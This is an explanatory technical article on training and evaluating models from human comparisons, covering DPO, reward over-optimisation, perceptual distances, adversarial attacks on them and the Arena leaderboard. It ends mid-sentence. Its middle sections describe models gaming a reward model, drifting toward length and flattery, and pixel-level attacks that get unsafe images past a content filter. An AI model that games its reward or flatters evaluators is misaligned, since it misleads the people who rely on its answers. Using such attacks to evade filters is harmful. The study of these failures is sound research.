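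$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)}$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model itself to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Each update raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the other's, and the change is larger if the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order.

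The same substitution works for rankings. If ρ_k stands for π(y_k | x)/π_ref(y_k | x), the Plackett-Luce probability of a ranking is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\rho_k^{\,\beta}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \rho_j^{\,\beta}}$$

Z(x) cancels again because it multiplies every strength by the same factor. The likelihood for an unordered top-K choice can similarly use ρ^β as each item's strength.

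DPO removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning and the need to generate responses during training. In tests on summaries, dialogue and the sentiment of film reviews, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as the older method. It keeps the reference model, the penalty β and every assumption of the choice model. It also can't measure how much one prompt matters relative to another, because any term that depends only on the prompt cancels along with Z(x).

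DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so training can reduce it by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to other responses, possibly ones that nobody has compared. Collecting new comparisons of the updated model's responses would reveal this problem, but the basic method uses a fixed set of comparisons.

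Image generators can be trained on comparisons too. People pick the better of two pictures made from the same prompt, and a network learns from their choices to score a picture together with its prompt. ImageReward and PickScore, both from 2023, are well-known examples. Developers use these scores to select the best of several pictures or to train the generator. The scores combine visual appeal with how well the picture fits the prompt, so they do not measure how alike two pictures look.

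### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model makes errors, and training favours outputs with high scores, including those that the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation occurs when, past some point, the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained several models to summarise Reddit posts, optimising each to a different degree against the same reward model. Labellers then compared the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the models' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

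Repeating such measurements with people is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in their place. It supplied the comparisons for training smaller reward models and then judged the results. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score follows the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and has vanished at about 148. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem.

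More comparisons move the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{D,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

D is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of quality among responses, and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The second term comes from selecting the best response. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average. If p is 1, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most about 4.5σ and a million allow about 5.4σ. Developers should therefore let D grow only with the logarithm of M.

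The proof treats the quality of each response as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise from some responses to others, but the pattern still fitted the experiments closely (R² of 97% to 99%), with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The experiments again used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, so they do not show how much human disagreement would change the result.

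### Length and flattery

The summary study also measured a bias towards longer summaries. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and the researchers checked how often the reward model scored the improved version higher. It did so for 82.8% of all edits, while a separate group of people preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time. For edits that shortened the summary, the rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. Most of the bias therefore arose in the reward model, though people may have had a weaker bias too. The trained models wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered their win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the larger model.

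Flattery can enter the same way if people prefer responses that agree with them. *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models adapt their outputs to an evaluator's biases in ways that make them less correct. Even a slight preference for flattery in the comparisons can make it almost universal in the trained model. Suppose that people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal responses 55% of the time, which gives it a score advantage of 0.2. If the original model wrote both equally often, the solution above makes the new model write the flattering one 55% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.1 and 98% with β = 0.05.

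### Remedies

The KL penalty is the most common safeguard against over-optimisation, but it may do little more than stop training earlier. In the 2022 experiments, it did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Correcting for length did not fix over-optimisation in DPO either, and may have made it worse.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger reward models and more training data help, though both cost money. It proposes training several reward models and combining their scores, for instance by using only the lowest score each response receives. A response then has to score well with all the models, so an error in one is less likely to decide the outcome. This is a practical form of the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues recommend for choosing the highest-scoring item, but it fails when all the models share an error, such as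 a bias towards length.

Fresh comparisons address the cause more directly, because people judge the current model's outputs. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) instead uses repeated human ratings to predict, before training, how much people would value the result of lightly optimising a given score.

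Whatever the training method, the score used in training can't also test the final system. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating that system with human judgements that weren't used in training.

### AI judges and rankings for robots

Researchers writing in 2026 still treat human comparisons as a standard part of training language models. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback the most prominent form of preference-based training in modern pipelines. Aouad and colleagues write that training after the initial stage typically involves a learned model of users' preferences. These are general descriptions rather than developers' figures, so they do not show what share of the judgements at leading companies still comes from people.

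The two main substitutes are AI judges and automatic checks. An AI judge is a model that answers the comparison questions, often by following written criteria. An automatic check computes the reward directly, for example by running tests on code. This avoids the errors of a reward model, but the check can have gaps, and it works only where a program can detect success.

In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) used an AI judge to train a simulated robot arm. The judge, the vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna, ordered sets of two to five images of the arm's attempts by progress on the task. In each of 182 rounds, every method got four pairs or rankings. The table gives the average success rate over five runs.

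| Feedback | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one call each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, two calls each | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings of 3, Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
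| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| True reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Among the AI-judged methods, rankings had the highest average on two tasks and pairs on the third, but the standard errors reach 22 percentage points. The comparison also favours rankings because the best of several ranking sizes was picked afterwards. The largest gap between the two ways of using the same rankings, 26% against 7%, was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.405).

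The rankings helped surprisingly little. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a ranking of five holds about as much information as 5.4 separate comparisons, so the runs with rankings should have had far more to learn from than the runs with pairs. Perhaps the AI judge made more errors with more images, or something other than the number of comparisons limited the robot. On Door Close, training on the true reward succeeded every time, so the task was not too hard.

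Asking fewer questions lowered the success rate. On Drawer Open, one ranking of three images per round took 182 calls to the judge, compared with 728 for single-call pairs, but the success rate averaged 49%, with individual runs between 0% and 85%. The experiments also provide little evidence about human rankings, since a person may tire or lose track when ordering five similar images.

### Picking the closest images in a search

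People can also use top-K choices to find a picture they can't describe in words. They judge closeness to the target picture rather than quality, and the program learns which picture they want instead of a general score.

Cox, Miller and colleagues (1996), in *Target Testing and the PicHunter Bayesian Multimedia Retrieval System*, built an early version. PicHunter shows four images, and the user marks the one most like the target, several if they seem equally close, or none. The program keeps a probability P(i) that each image i in the database is the target. After each answer it computes

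$$P(i) \leftarrow P(i) \prod_{j\ \text{marked}} q_j(i) \prod_{j\ \text{unmarked}} \left(1 - q_j(i)\right)$$

and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the user marks nothing, they stay the same. Here q_j(i) is the chance that someone looking for image i would mark image j. It is high if j is closer to i than the other displayed images are, as measured by 18 simple features such as the amount of blue or the contrast. The program then shows the four most probable images that it has not yet ruled out.

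If each answer is 1.75 times as likely for the true target as for some other image, ten answers multiply the target's probability relative to that image by about 269. But if the user and the program judge similarity differently, the same multiplication lowers the target's probability.

Cox and colleagues tested PicHunter on 4,522 photographs. Looking through them at random, four at a time, would take about 565 rounds on average.

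| Users | Searches | Targets found | Average rounds in successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of PicHunter's developers | 20 | 20 | 53 |
| A programmer | 24 | 19 | 57 |
| Eight secretaries | 11 | 6 | 75 |

The averages leave out the failed searches, so they overstate how well the system worked for the secretaries. The target also stayed on the screen throughout, which is easier than remembering it. One secretary looking for a flamingo picked images with curves like the bird's neck, but none of the 18 features measured curvature. Papathomas, Cox and colleagues later studied human judgements of similarity to improve the program's model of its users, in *Psychophysical experiments on the PicHunter image retrieval system* (2001). They also confirmed in tests with people that displaying the most informative images works better than displaying the most probable ones.

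*Robust Relevance Feedback for Interactive Known-Item Video Search* (Ma and Ngo, 2025) adapts PicHunter to a collection of 1.4 million video clips. A search starts from a short text description. In each round, the user sees five pairs of clips and picks the clip closer to the target in each pair. Three neural networks measure similarity in different ways, and the program estimates which of them fits each answer. After seven rounds, the target ranked first in 54.7% of searches, compared with 49.5% for a version of PicHunter that gives all three networks equal weight.

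The advantage shrank to 63.8% against 62.3% when both programs discarded every clip that had ranked below 5,000 on the text description. This step could not discard the target in this test, because every target started within the top 5,000, but in real searches it sometimes would.

Ma and Ngo chose pairs because picking four clips out of eight could take 22 mental comparisons, while judging four pairs takes only four. But picking four out of eight also gives the order of 16 pairs instead of four, and they did not test which format works better for people. Other recent systems don't ask users to mark results. In *GenIR* (2025), for example, the user rewrites a text query after seeing each result.

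Ma and Ngo's main experiments used simulated users, which had access to the target and answered by a majority vote of the same three networks that the search program used. These users therefore never judged by something the program did not measure, unlike the secretary, who judged by the flamingo's neck. Real people may also be harder to work with. *A Sanity Check on Composed Image Retrieval* (2026) found that written feedback from real users was sometimes less effective than simulated feedback, possibly because people wrote less detail.

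## Learning perceptual distance from similarity judgements

PicHunter's developers chose its 18 features by hand. A learned perceptual distance instead uses thousands of features from a neural network and weights each one based on people's comparisons.

In each comparison, people judge which of two altered images is closer to a reference image. A program computes the distance from the reference to each altered image and predicts that people will pick the nearer one. Training then adjusts how the program computes distance to make these predictions more accurate.

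### From features to a predicted choice

A network that classifies photographs processes them in layers. At each position in the image, each layer computes a list of numbers, called features, which respond to patterns such as edges, textures or parts of objects. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, used these features to build a distance called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). The distance between a reference x and an altered copy x₀ is

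$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^l_{hw} - \hat{y}^l_{0hw}\right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

ŷ is the list of features at layer l and position (h, w), scaled to length one, and H and W are the layer's height and width. Each feature has a weight in w, and ⊙ multiplies each difference by its weight. The formula squares the weighted differences, averages them over positions and adds up the averages from each layer.

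Suppose there are only two features, fine texture and brightness. The grainy copy C of the horse photograph differs from R by 0.3 in texture and 0.1 in brightness, and the brighter copy A differs by 0.1 in texture and 0.3 in brightness. With equal weights, both distances are 0.10. If people say that C is closer, training raises the weight of brightness relative to texture. With a weight of 2 for brightness and 1 for texture, C's distance is 0.13 and A's is 0.37.

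A second, very small network turns the two distances into a probability ĥ that people will pick the second copy. Training minimises

$$-h \log \hat{h} - (1-h)\log(1-\hat{h})$$

where h is the share of people who picked it. If two judges disagree, h is 0.5, and the loss is smallest when the predicted probability is 0.5 too. Zhang and colleagues also tried a loss that demands the same minimum gap between the two distances for every pair, but the small network worked better.

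### LPIPS and the BAPPS data

Zhang and colleagues collected BAPPS, a set of about 484,000 comparisons from Mechanical Turk, to train and test LPIPS. Workers saw a patch of 64 × 64 pixels with two distorted versions and took about three seconds to pick the one closer to the original. Some distortions were simple, such as blur, noise or a small shift, and others came from neural networks. Part of the test data came from real programs that sharpen video, colour old photographs or enlarge images. Small patches show little of a picture's content, so people had to judge mainly by texture and colour.

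The table shows how often each distance matched an individual answer in the test data. L2 is the pixel-by-pixel distance, SSIM is an older formula based on local brightness, contrast and structure, and AlexNet is a 2012 image classifier.

| Distance | Distorted patches | Outputs of real programs | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
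| Network with random parameters | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| AlexNet, equal weights | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| AlexNet, learned weights | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| AlexNet, all parameters retrained | 80.6% | 64.3% | 69.7% |
| People | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement over L2 came from AlexNet's features, before any training on comparisons. Learning the weights added about one percentage point. Retraining the whole network improved the distance for the kinds of distortion in the training data, but made it slightly worse for the outputs of real programs. Networks that learned their features without class labels did nearly as well as AlexNet, and the best of them scored 68.4%.

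The figures for human agreement are a little too high because they count each judge as agreeing with their own vote. If a share p of the judges picked one copy, Zhang and colleagues calculated agreement as p² + (1 − p)². When four of five judges pick the same copy, this formula gives 68%, but only 6 of the 10 pairs of judges (60%) agree. Correcting for self-agreement lowers overall human agreement from 73.9% to about 67%. LPIPS therefore predicted a person's answer at least as well as another person's answer did, although always predicting the majority's choice would do better than either.

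Zhang and colleagues found that networks with better features for classification also tended to match human judgements better. However, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites evidence that this relation can reverse. It also questions whether deep features are necessary, and proposes a distance based on linear prediction instead of a deep network.

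### DreamSim and the NIGHTS data

Patches can't show whether two pictures differ in pose, layout or the number of objects. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) aimed for a distance that covers such differences between whole images. They made 100,000 triplets with Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. All three pictures in a triplet came from the same prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category, so they showed the same kind of thing in different ways.

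Mechanical Turk workers then judged the triplets in up to ten rounds. A triplet stayed in only while all its votes were for the same picture. The final dataset, NIGHTS, contains 20,019 triplets with at least six votes each and an average of seven. Fu and colleagues wanted judgements that people make automatically and share with others, so they removed triplets on which people might attend to different things.

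DreamSim joins the features of three large networks: DINO, which learned from images alone, and two versions of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Training adjusts a small set of added parameters, about 0.67% of each network's total. Its loss is

$$\max\left(0,\ 0.05 - (d_{\text{rejected}} - d_{\text{chosen}})\right)$$

If the chosen picture is at distance 0.30 and the rejected one at 0.33, the loss is 0.02. The loss falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.05, so comparisons with a gap at least that large no longer affect training.

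DreamSim matched the human choice in 96.16% of NIGHTS test triplets, compared with about 90% for DINO before this training. NIGHTS excludes the cases on which people disagreed, so this score doesn't show that DreamSim improves on the 70% that LPIPS reached on BAPPS. In a later comparison on BAPPS, DreamSim scored 68.3% and LPIPS 68.4%. On NIGHTS, LPIPS scored 76.4%.

Judges can vote unanimously on a triplet that other people would disagree about. If 80% of people prefer one picture, seven judges will all pick it about 21% of the time. Some of DreamSim's remaining errors may therefore be on such triplets.

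DreamSim's accuracy fell more when Fu and colleagues removed the foreground of the images than when they removed the background. Its accuracy also depended on colour and shading, but mirroring the reference image affected it less.

### Similarity in one respect

People asked which picture is closer must decide for themselves which differences matter. Zhang and colleagues noticed this problem and added a second test with a correct answer, in which people briefly saw two patches and said whether they were the same. Distances that did well on one test generally did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.928, so the comparisons weren't just a matter of taste. But the second test measures only whether people notice a difference, not how they weigh a change of pose against a change of light.

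*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, July 2026) introduced Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity (TPIPS). This metric takes two pictures and a phrase such as "lighting" or "cat pose", and computes how similar the pictures are in that respect.

The training data are odd-one-out judgements, a kind of judgement that other researchers use to reshape classifiers. A language model wrote three versions of each prompt, and an image generator drew a picture from each version, so that each picture would be the odd one out in some respects. For each aspect, five people then picked the odd picture or answered "can't tell". The dataset has 24,342 triplets, 257,391 triplet-aspect pairs and about 1.04 million votes.

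If a person picks picture k as the odd one, the other two, i and j, should be the most similar pair. The predicted probability of this answer is

$$P(k \text{ is odd} \mid c) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}(c)/\tau}}{e^{s_{12}(c)/\tau} + e^{s_{13}(c)/\tau} + e^{s_{23}(c)/\tau}}$$

where s(c) is the similarity of two pictures in aspect c and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the prediction. If pictures 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.8, the other pairs have 0.5 and 0.4, and τ is 0.1, picture 3 is the odd one with a probability of 94%. Training raises the probability of the answers that people gave.

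On new triplets, LPIPS matched 46.2% of the votes and DreamSim 50.5%, while guessing would match a third. The general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 58.4% when told the aspect, and the best version of TPIPS reached 64.7%. Wang and colleagues report 67.5% human agreement, but their formula again counts people as agreeing with themselves. Without those self-matches, two different people agree roughly 59% of the time.

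DreamSim did much better when people chose the picture that looked most different overall, matching 65.1% of their votes. A version of TPIPS matched 66.5%. A single distance can therefore describe overall similarity fairly well, but it can't describe similarity in every respect. Suppose A has the same pose as R but different lighting, and C has the same lighting as R but a different pose. A fixed distance puts the same picture closer to R whether people are judging pose or lighting, so it must be wrong about one of them, however much data it learns from.

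Wang and colleagues designed their triplets to produce such conflicts, so the results don't show how common these conflicts are among ordinary pictures. TPIPS also doesn't separate the aspects completely. Given a picture of two ducks and the aspect "number of objects", it scored other pairs of ducks as more similar than pairs of other things. It also needs far more computation than LPIPS or DreamSim.

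Choosing a perceptual distance for a threat model therefore also involves choosing which differences count. A change of lighting may leave an image of a horse in the same class, while an equally noticeable change to the horse's head may not.

### Sampling a mental category

All these distances need a reference picture. The categories people have in mind, such as a happy face, have no single reference picture. A method called Markov chain Monte Carlo with people uses repeated comparisons to draw examples from such a category.

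The program starts with any face and changes it at random to get a second face. A person chooses which of the two is the better example of a happy face, and the program keeps that face and changes it at random again. The series of kept faces is a Markov chain, which means that each step depends only on the current face.

Suppose that people choose in proportion to fit, f, so that a face that fits the category three times as well wins three times as often. The chance of moving from x to y, once the program has proposed y, is

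$$P(x \to y) = \frac{f(y)}{f(x) + f(y)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with fit as the strength. Multiplying by the fit of the starting face gives

$$f(x)\,P(x \to y) = \frac{f(x)\,f(y)}{f(x)+f(y)} = f(y)\,P(y \to x)$$

The middle expression stays the same if x and y are swapped. So once the chain visits faces in proportion to their fit, moves from x to y are as common as moves from y to x, and the proportions stay constant. Statisticians use the same rule, with a computed f, to decide whether a sampling program should accept a proposed step. Here the person decides, so nobody has to know f.

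If there are only two faces and x fits three times as well as y, the person moves from x to y a quarter of the time and from y to x three quarters of the time. In the long run, the chain spends three quarters of its time at x.

This result depends on how people choose. If they pick the better face more reliably than the rule assumes, say nine times in ten, the chain spends 90% of its time at x and the category appears narrower than it is. If they follow the rule but answer one question in ten at random, the chain spends 72.5% of its time at x and the category appears slightly broader. The program must also propose y from x as often as x from y, and its changes must be able to reach every face. People's idea of a happy face must stay the same throughout, and people who share a chain must have the same idea. The chain must also run long enough for its starting point not to matter, which can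 take many answers because neighbouring faces are alike.

Martin, Griffiths and Sanborn (2012) used the method to estimate the categories of happy and sad faces. It gave better estimates from fewer trials than reverse correlation, an older method that averages randomly altered images according to people's responses.

A program can also run a Markov chain on comparisons that people have already made. In Rank Centrality, the chain moves from item to item and is more likely to move to one that has often beaten the current item. The share of time it spends at each item estimates that item's Bradley-Terry strength. Talebi, Amid and colleagues (2020), in *Rank-Smoothed Pairwise Learning in Perceptual Quality Assessment*, applied this method to 17 million answers about the sharpness and exposure of photographs. They trained a network on a mix of the raw vote shares for each pair and the shares implied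 by the chain. An even mix predicted majority votes on new pairs better than either source alone.

### Distances for sound

The same approach works for sound. DPAM, which Manocha and colleagues introduced in 2020, is an audio counterpart of LPIPS. Online listeners heard a recording and a version altered by noise, echo or compression, and said whether the two were identical. The program varied the strength of the alteration to find the point at which listeners began to notice it. A network then learned a distance from their answers. Developers can use this distance to train programs that remove noise from speech, because it penalises the errors that people hear. A 2021 successor, CDPAM, added comparisons among three recordings.

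### Attacks on a learned distance

Small changes to a picture can fool a distance that relies on a neural network, just as they can fool a classifier. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025), the attacker changes each pixel of the reference picture in a NIGHTS triplet by at most 4/255 of the brightness range to make the wrong picture appear closer. CLIP ViT-B/32 picked the right picture in 85.1% of triplets before the attack and 0.0% after it. DreamSim fell from 96.2% to 0.5%. Under attack, both scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

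The opposite error is also possible, because two pictures that look nothing alike can have almost the same features. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and changed it until its CLIP features matched those of a photograph. The result looked like noise, yet its similarity to the photograph was 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. A limit on the distance between CLIP features would therefore let an attacker replace the photograph with noise, which is a concern for anyone who trains a classifier against attacks bounded by LPIPS or a similar distance.

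### Making the distance robust

Two earlier projects by Ghazanfari and colleagues tried to prevent such attacks. R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to LPIPS, pairing altered images with the original human answers from BAPPS. LipSim trains a network to imitate DreamSim, with the constraint that its features can't move farther than the input does in L2 norm. If an attacker moves the reference by at most ε, its distance to either candidate can then change by at most ε, so the gap between the two distances can shrink by at most 2ε. The attack therefore can't change any choice where the gap is larger than 2ε.

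Croce and colleagues used adversarial training on CLIP before any training on human comparisons. They tested two existing losses, both on ImageNet photographs. The first, TeCoA, is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x+\delta)}}$$

Here f_k is the similarity between the features of the image and those of a caption such as "A photo of [class k]", and y is the correct class. For each image, the program searches for the alteration δ that makes the correct caption least probable, then adjusts the image network to make that caption more probable.

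The second loss, FARE, uses no class labels:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\lVert \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta) \right\rVert_2^2$$

The program searches for the alteration that moves the new network's features, φ, farthest from the original network's features for the unaltered photograph. Training then moves φ back toward those original features, so other programs built on CLIP can still use the new ones.

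The table shows accuracy before and after attacks of at most 4/255 per pixel. The FARE and TeCoA rows all use CLIP ViT-B/32.

| Distance | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 6% to 7% |
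| CLIP with FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 20.3% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 91.0% | 79.1% | 74.1% | 29.2% |
| CLIP with FARE, then NIGHTS | 95.3% | 80.8% | 75.1% | 22.2% |

LipSim's guarantee is for attacks measured in the L2 norm. It did better, scoring 53.1% on NIGHTS, against attacks with an L2 norm of at most 3. The attacks in the table can reach an L2 norm of about 6, because small changes to all 150,528 pixel values add up.

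Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 55.4% with FARE and 58.3% with TeCoA. But its agreement with people on unaltered NIGHTS triplets rose by about six points, although neither loss uses human comparisons. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that tiny changes can flip, leaving features that depend more on shape and content, as human judgements do, but they have not tested this directly.

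A weak attack doesn't seem to explain the robustness. A FARE network of similar size but different design had 74.3% accuracy on NIGHTS under a 100-step attack, and extending the attack to 1,000 steps did not lower it. An attack that needs no gradients found no further errors.

The results on BAPPS are much weaker. Even the best network in the study had only 30.2% accuracy under attack, below the 50% expected from guessing. One likely reason is that the two distorted patches are often about equally close to the reference, so a small shift in the features reverses the choice. NIGHTS contains only triplets on which all judges agreed, so the two images in each triplet probably differ more in their distance from the reference. If so, these learned distances are least reliable under attack when they compare fine differences between altered copies of one image.

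### Filtering harmful images

Croce and colleagues also tested whether robust distances could keep pornography out of a dataset. Their filter compares each new image with 1,500 labelled ones, divided equally among safe, unsafe and borderline, and gives it the label of the nearest one. The attacker tries to make an unsafe image pass as safe, and can change each pixel by up to 8/255. They know the network but not the labelled images, so they move the unsafe image's features towards those of 16 other safe images.

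| Distance | Unsafe images labelled unsafe | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| DreamSim | 95.6% | 5.4% |
| R-LPIPS | 62.6% | 35.2% |
| LipSim | 65.8% | 26.2% |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0% | 70.4% |

FARE worked better than TeCoA here, probably because it stays closer to CLIP's original features, which cover more than the ImageNet classes. After the attack, 18.6% of the unsafe images still passed as safe with FARE, and the other unsafe images it missed counted as borderline.

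The filter used for the image collection LAION-5B caught 99.6% of unsafe images without an attack. It caught 28.2% when the attacker knew only the filter's image network, and none when the attacker knew the whole filter. Rejecting every image flagged by either this filter or the FARE filter raised the 28.2% to 91.0%, but lowered the share of ordinary safe images that passed from 98.2% to 89.6%.

Further training on NIGHTS made some of these filters worse, even though it improved agreement with human judgements. In a similar test with photographs of guns, the FARE network caught 92.4% of attacked images before this training and less than 70% after it. Croce and colleagues suspect that the training fits the network too closely to the comparison task.

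## Choosing between models by human comparison

Human comparisons can also help people choose between finished models. OpenAI's labellers compared responses from InstructGPT and GPT-3 to measure which model was better, and their answers did not change either model. The items on the scale are whole models, but in each comparison a person sees only one response from each. The answer therefore depends on the prompt and on how good those particular responses are. A model's score averages over prompts, responses and voters, so different prompts or voters could change the ranking.

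### From a prompt to a leaderboard

The best-known test of this kind is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website that began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows responses from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for the better response or calls a tie. Arena then uses all the votes to fit a Bradley-Terry score for each model.

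*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the details of the fit. Each win counts twice, and a tie counts as one win for each side. If A gets 40 votes, B gets 30 and another 30 are ties, A has 110 of 200 wins, or 55%. On Arena's scale, as in the Elo system, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so A scores 35 points above B. Arena's developers also suggested dropping the ties, which would give A 57% of the wins and a lead of 50 points. To set the overall level, Arena fixed one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points.

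To estimate the uncertainty in the scores, a program draws a new set of votes at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, and fits the scores again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of a model's scores forms its interval. Arena has also used these intervals to rank models. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.

Voters may also favour long or heavily formatted responses. Arena's correction for style adds terms to the fit for features such as length, headings and lists. With length alone, the probability becomes

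$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

The fit estimates γ, the effect of length, together with the scores. Suppose that A and B are equally good but A's responses are twice as long, so z is 1/3. If γ is 0.6, A wins 55% of the votes. Without the correction, A would lead by 35 points, and with it the two scores are equal. The correction can separate length from quality only because each model's responses vary in length from prompt to prompt. If long responses win because they contain more useful information, the correction removes an advantage that the model deserved.

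### Arena in late 2026

Arena reported in 2026 that more than 10 million people use its site each month and that they have cast over 82 million votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that the company earns its revenue from a paid evaluation service. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised the money in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion and is moving beyond preference votes to measure factual accuracy and how well models work as agents. Arena has an obvious conflict of interest, which TechCrunch describes in the title of its article, *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*.

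The table uses scores for 16 to 22 November from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The last column is calculated from those scores, counting a tie as half a win.

| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Expected win rate of first place against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51% |
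| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 | 53% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 54% |
| 30 | GLM 5.3 | 1482 ± 5 | 34,708 | 56% |

The leading model would lose to the thirtieth-ranked model in 44% of direct comparisons. It leads second place by 7 points, with an uncertainty of about 11 points if the errors in the two scores are independent. The top three models would share first place under the interval rule, and the fourth is borderline.

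More votes would narrow the interval only slowly. For evenly matched models, it is roughly ±680/√n points after n votes, or ±10 for the leading model's 4,262 votes. Two models 7 points apart would each need about 19,000 votes before the interval for their difference excluded zero. In early September, when IT之家 reported scores of 1507 and 1505 for the top two, each would have needed about 230,000.

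The ranking also depends on the task. In the November table for web development, a version of Claude Fable 5.2 was first and Gemini 4 Carbon was fourth, 55 points behind. In the overall table, another setting of Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh. People vote between two responses to the same prompt, so a narrow win on a casual question counts as much as avoiding a dangerous error, the problem that Whitfill and Slocum describe.

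Someone choosing a model for a particular job may learn more from a blind comparison on their own prompts. But small differences take many comparisons to confirm there too, such as about 600 to distinguish a win rate of 54% from an even match.

### Removing a few votes

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to remove to change the top of a leaderboard. They looked for the most damaging votes, since removing votes at random mostly tests the same uncertainty as the intervals. Trying every possible set of votes is impossible, so their program uses an approximation:

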